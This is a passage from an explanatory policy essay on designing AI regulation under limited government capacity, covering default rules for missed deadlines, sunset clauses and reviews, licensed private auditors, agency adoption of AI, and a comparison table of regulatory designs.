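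Agencies often miss deadlines because they face no consequences for it. Kornbluh proposes default rules that take effect if an AI agency is late, and cites American hazardous-waste law as a precedent. In 1984 Congress provided that many hazardous wastes would be banned from landfills if the Environmental Protection Agency missed a set date for writing treatment standards for them.

A strict default gives companies a reason to want the agency to finish its rule sooner. If the default would cost a developer $50 million a year and the agency's rule would cost it $10 million, the developer saves $40 million a year once the agency finishes. If there is no rule by default, the developer saves $10 million for every year of delay.

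Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, published his plan, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), on 17 November, according to Targeted News Service. It would give NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies six months to define and publish hazard levels for AI, along with the safeguards each level requires. The levels would be similar to the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle germs, and would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The plan does not provide for what happens if the agencies miss the deadline. One possible default would be to treat every model above a certain size as belonging to the highest level until they finish.

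Six months is ambitious, given that the European standards bodies had almost two years for the AI Act's high-risk standards and still missed their deadline. An agency that rushes to avoid a harsh default may also publish a poor standard, which companies would then spend years following or challenging.

Another objection to strict defaults is that legislators may not let them take effect. The EU AI Act's high-risk duties were effectively a strict default, because they were due to start whether or not the standards were ready, but legislators postponed them. A default shortens the delay only if the companies it threatens believe that legislators will let it take effect.

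### Sunset clauses and regular reviews

A sunset clause may speed up the first rule indirectly. It limits how long a mistake lasts, so legislators may be willing to act on weaker evidence. Regular reviews have the same purpose. Xavier recommends reviews every three or six months that must cover incidents, near misses and changes in the models.

The interval between reviews matters a great deal at AI's current pace. If the length of task that models can finish doubles every four months, it grows 1.7-fold between quarterly reviews, 2.8-fold between half-yearly ones, and 512-fold over the three years of a typical sunset clause. A sunset clause without earlier reviews is therefore a poor way to keep a technical threshold up to date, though it may suit a broad policy choice.

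The Great American AI Act, the draft federal bill of June 2026, shows how a sunset clause can weaken government capacity. Its three-year limit on the ban on state laws is a sensible safeguard in case the federal rules turn out badly. But Roll Call reports that the bill would also have ended the US testing centre's powers three years after enactment. If the centre needed 26 months to recruit, about as long as the EU's AI Office had between its staffing plan and its main powers, it would have only ten months at full strength. Good candidates might also hesitate to take a job that might not last. It would be safer to let the restrictions expire but keep the staff who study whether they work.

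### Licensed private auditors

Governments that cannot hire enough testers can require developers to pay private ones. Under the same draft bill, large developers would have had to hire an "Independent Verification Organization" licensed by the US centre. According to Roll Call (2026), these auditors would have checked twice a year whether a developer met the law's safety requirements and had an adequate safety plan. Violations would have cost up to $1 million a day. This shortens the wait for skilled staff because private firms can match industry salaries more easily than a ministry can.

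Illinois and California have gone further than Congress by passing laws on outside auditors. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, both systems will start soon, so neither has a record of audits yet.

Auditors may also lack reliable methods. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed framework for frontier AI, objects that the framework's audits and evaluations depend on certified assessors and methods that do not exist yet, including ways to measure loss of control. It expects both to take several years to develop. If a law requires audits before then, developers may receive certificates that mean little.

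An auditor whose client can replace it also has a reason to be lenient. According to Kornbluh, a bill from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs addresses this by having the government assign the testers, who would check models before release or broad internal use. Half-yearly audits would also lag behind releases, because at the average interval in METR's log, OpenAI would release two or three better models between one audit and the next. The experts advising Governor Newsom want licensed auditors to watch the largest developers continuously.

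Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a body modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which the American securities industry polices brokers. OpenAI's Sam Altman praised the idea, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a mistake. Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA works only because a government agency supervises it and it enforces laws passed by Congress. The advocacy group Better Markets finds little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with that support. Private auditors can therefore supplement a regulator but cannot adequately replace one.

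### AI inside government

Governments could also use AI to speed up their own work. Nick Caputo of Johns Hopkins University describes bureaucracy as a system for perceiving, reasoning, deciding and remembering at scale, and expects AI to improve all four. He hopes AI will also make officials' reasoning easier for the public to examine.

The economist James Broughel is sceptical, arguing in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026) that the main obstacle is officials' incentives, which better tools do not change. An agency that has already made up its mind could use AI to produce a more convincing justification without revealing its real reasons to the public.

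Broughel's best example is the American system of public comments. An agency that proposes a rule must consider what people write about it, and comments improve rules. Almost all of the 52 government offices the GAO surveyed said that comments had led to at least some substantive changes. A detailed comment used to require expertise and effort, so it showed that the sender had something at stake. AI lets people produce such comments with little of either. Officials may start to give all detailed comments less weight, which would give people with real knowledge less reason to write. Even before generative AI, New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 internet rule were fabricated.

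Caputo accepts that legal reforms are probably necessary, but argues in reply that Congress, courts and the public could also use AI to check agencies. The two agree more than their essays' titles suggest, but they differ on whether better tools would create pressure for better decisions or reform has to come first.

Even if Caputo is right, AI would speed up only some stages. Suppose officials spend six months drafting a rule and reading comments, and negotiation, consultation periods and court cases take another 18. If AI makes the drafting and reading ten times as fast, the total falls by less than a quarter, from 24 months to 18.6. AI may help more with monitoring and enforcement, where staff search large amounts of data, although METR found that agents reading OpenAI's records were often unreliable.

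Agencies also have to adopt the tools first. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025), a Forethought study, found that private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI, and that the gap was widening. Public-sector workers also reported using AI less than most Americans did. The Defense Department accounted for between 70% and 90% of federal AI contracts, so civilian regulators were probably further behind than the overall figures indicate. But the number of AI uses that civilian agencies disclosed more than doubled between 2023 and 2024.

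These figures date from April 2025 and may understate today's use. But several causes Vaintrob lists are slow to change, including old computer systems, complicated procurement and officials who gain little from trying something new. An agency that puts off adoption until a crisis will have less time to test the tools. If a regulator buys them from a developer it supervises, that developer may gain influence over its own oversight.

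### Designs for a regulator with few resources

The table separates what governments have tried from what they have only discussed, and gives the main thing each design requires.

| Design | Status for AI | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Code of practice | In use in the EU since 2025 | A law that gives companies a reason to sign |
| Computing threshold | In force in the EU and California | Little, until the number needs updating |
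| Capability trigger | Voluntary in companies' frameworks, proposed for law | Expensive tests |
| Default rule | Proposed; exists in hazardous-waste law | Legislators who will not postpone it |
| Sunset clause | Proposed in the federal draft | Staff to review the rule before it expires |
| Licensed auditors | Laws passed in Illinois and California | Auditing methods and officials to supervise auditors |
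| AI inside government | Under way, unevenly | Good data, secure systems and skilled buyers |

A regulator with very little money could use a computing threshold and a default rule. Developers know roughly how much computing they use, and a default takes effect without an official writing a standard. The regulator would still need a few investigators to check what companies tell it and lawyers to enforce the rule. Duties to report specific events are also fairly cheap if the law describes the events clearly.

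Private auditing saves the state less than it seems to. The federal draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the US centre, about ten times its current budget, plus fees from auditors and large developers, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. It would also have let the centre pay experts above the normal government scale. Some of that money was for other work, but a centre that licenses auditors needs people who can recognise a bad audit. Kelly's plan would need more public staff, because it would place federal examiners inside the leading developers, as the government does at large banks. Ten examiners at each of six companies would total 60, more than the roughly 40 people in the EU's AI safety unit.

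The rules that are easiest to administer are also the least precise. A computing threshold covers some harmless models and misses some dangerous ones, and a strict default may hold back useful products until an agency finishes its work. A government with few experts may still do better to accept those errors and correct them at regular reviews than to pass a rule triggered by capabilities it lacks the resources to measure.
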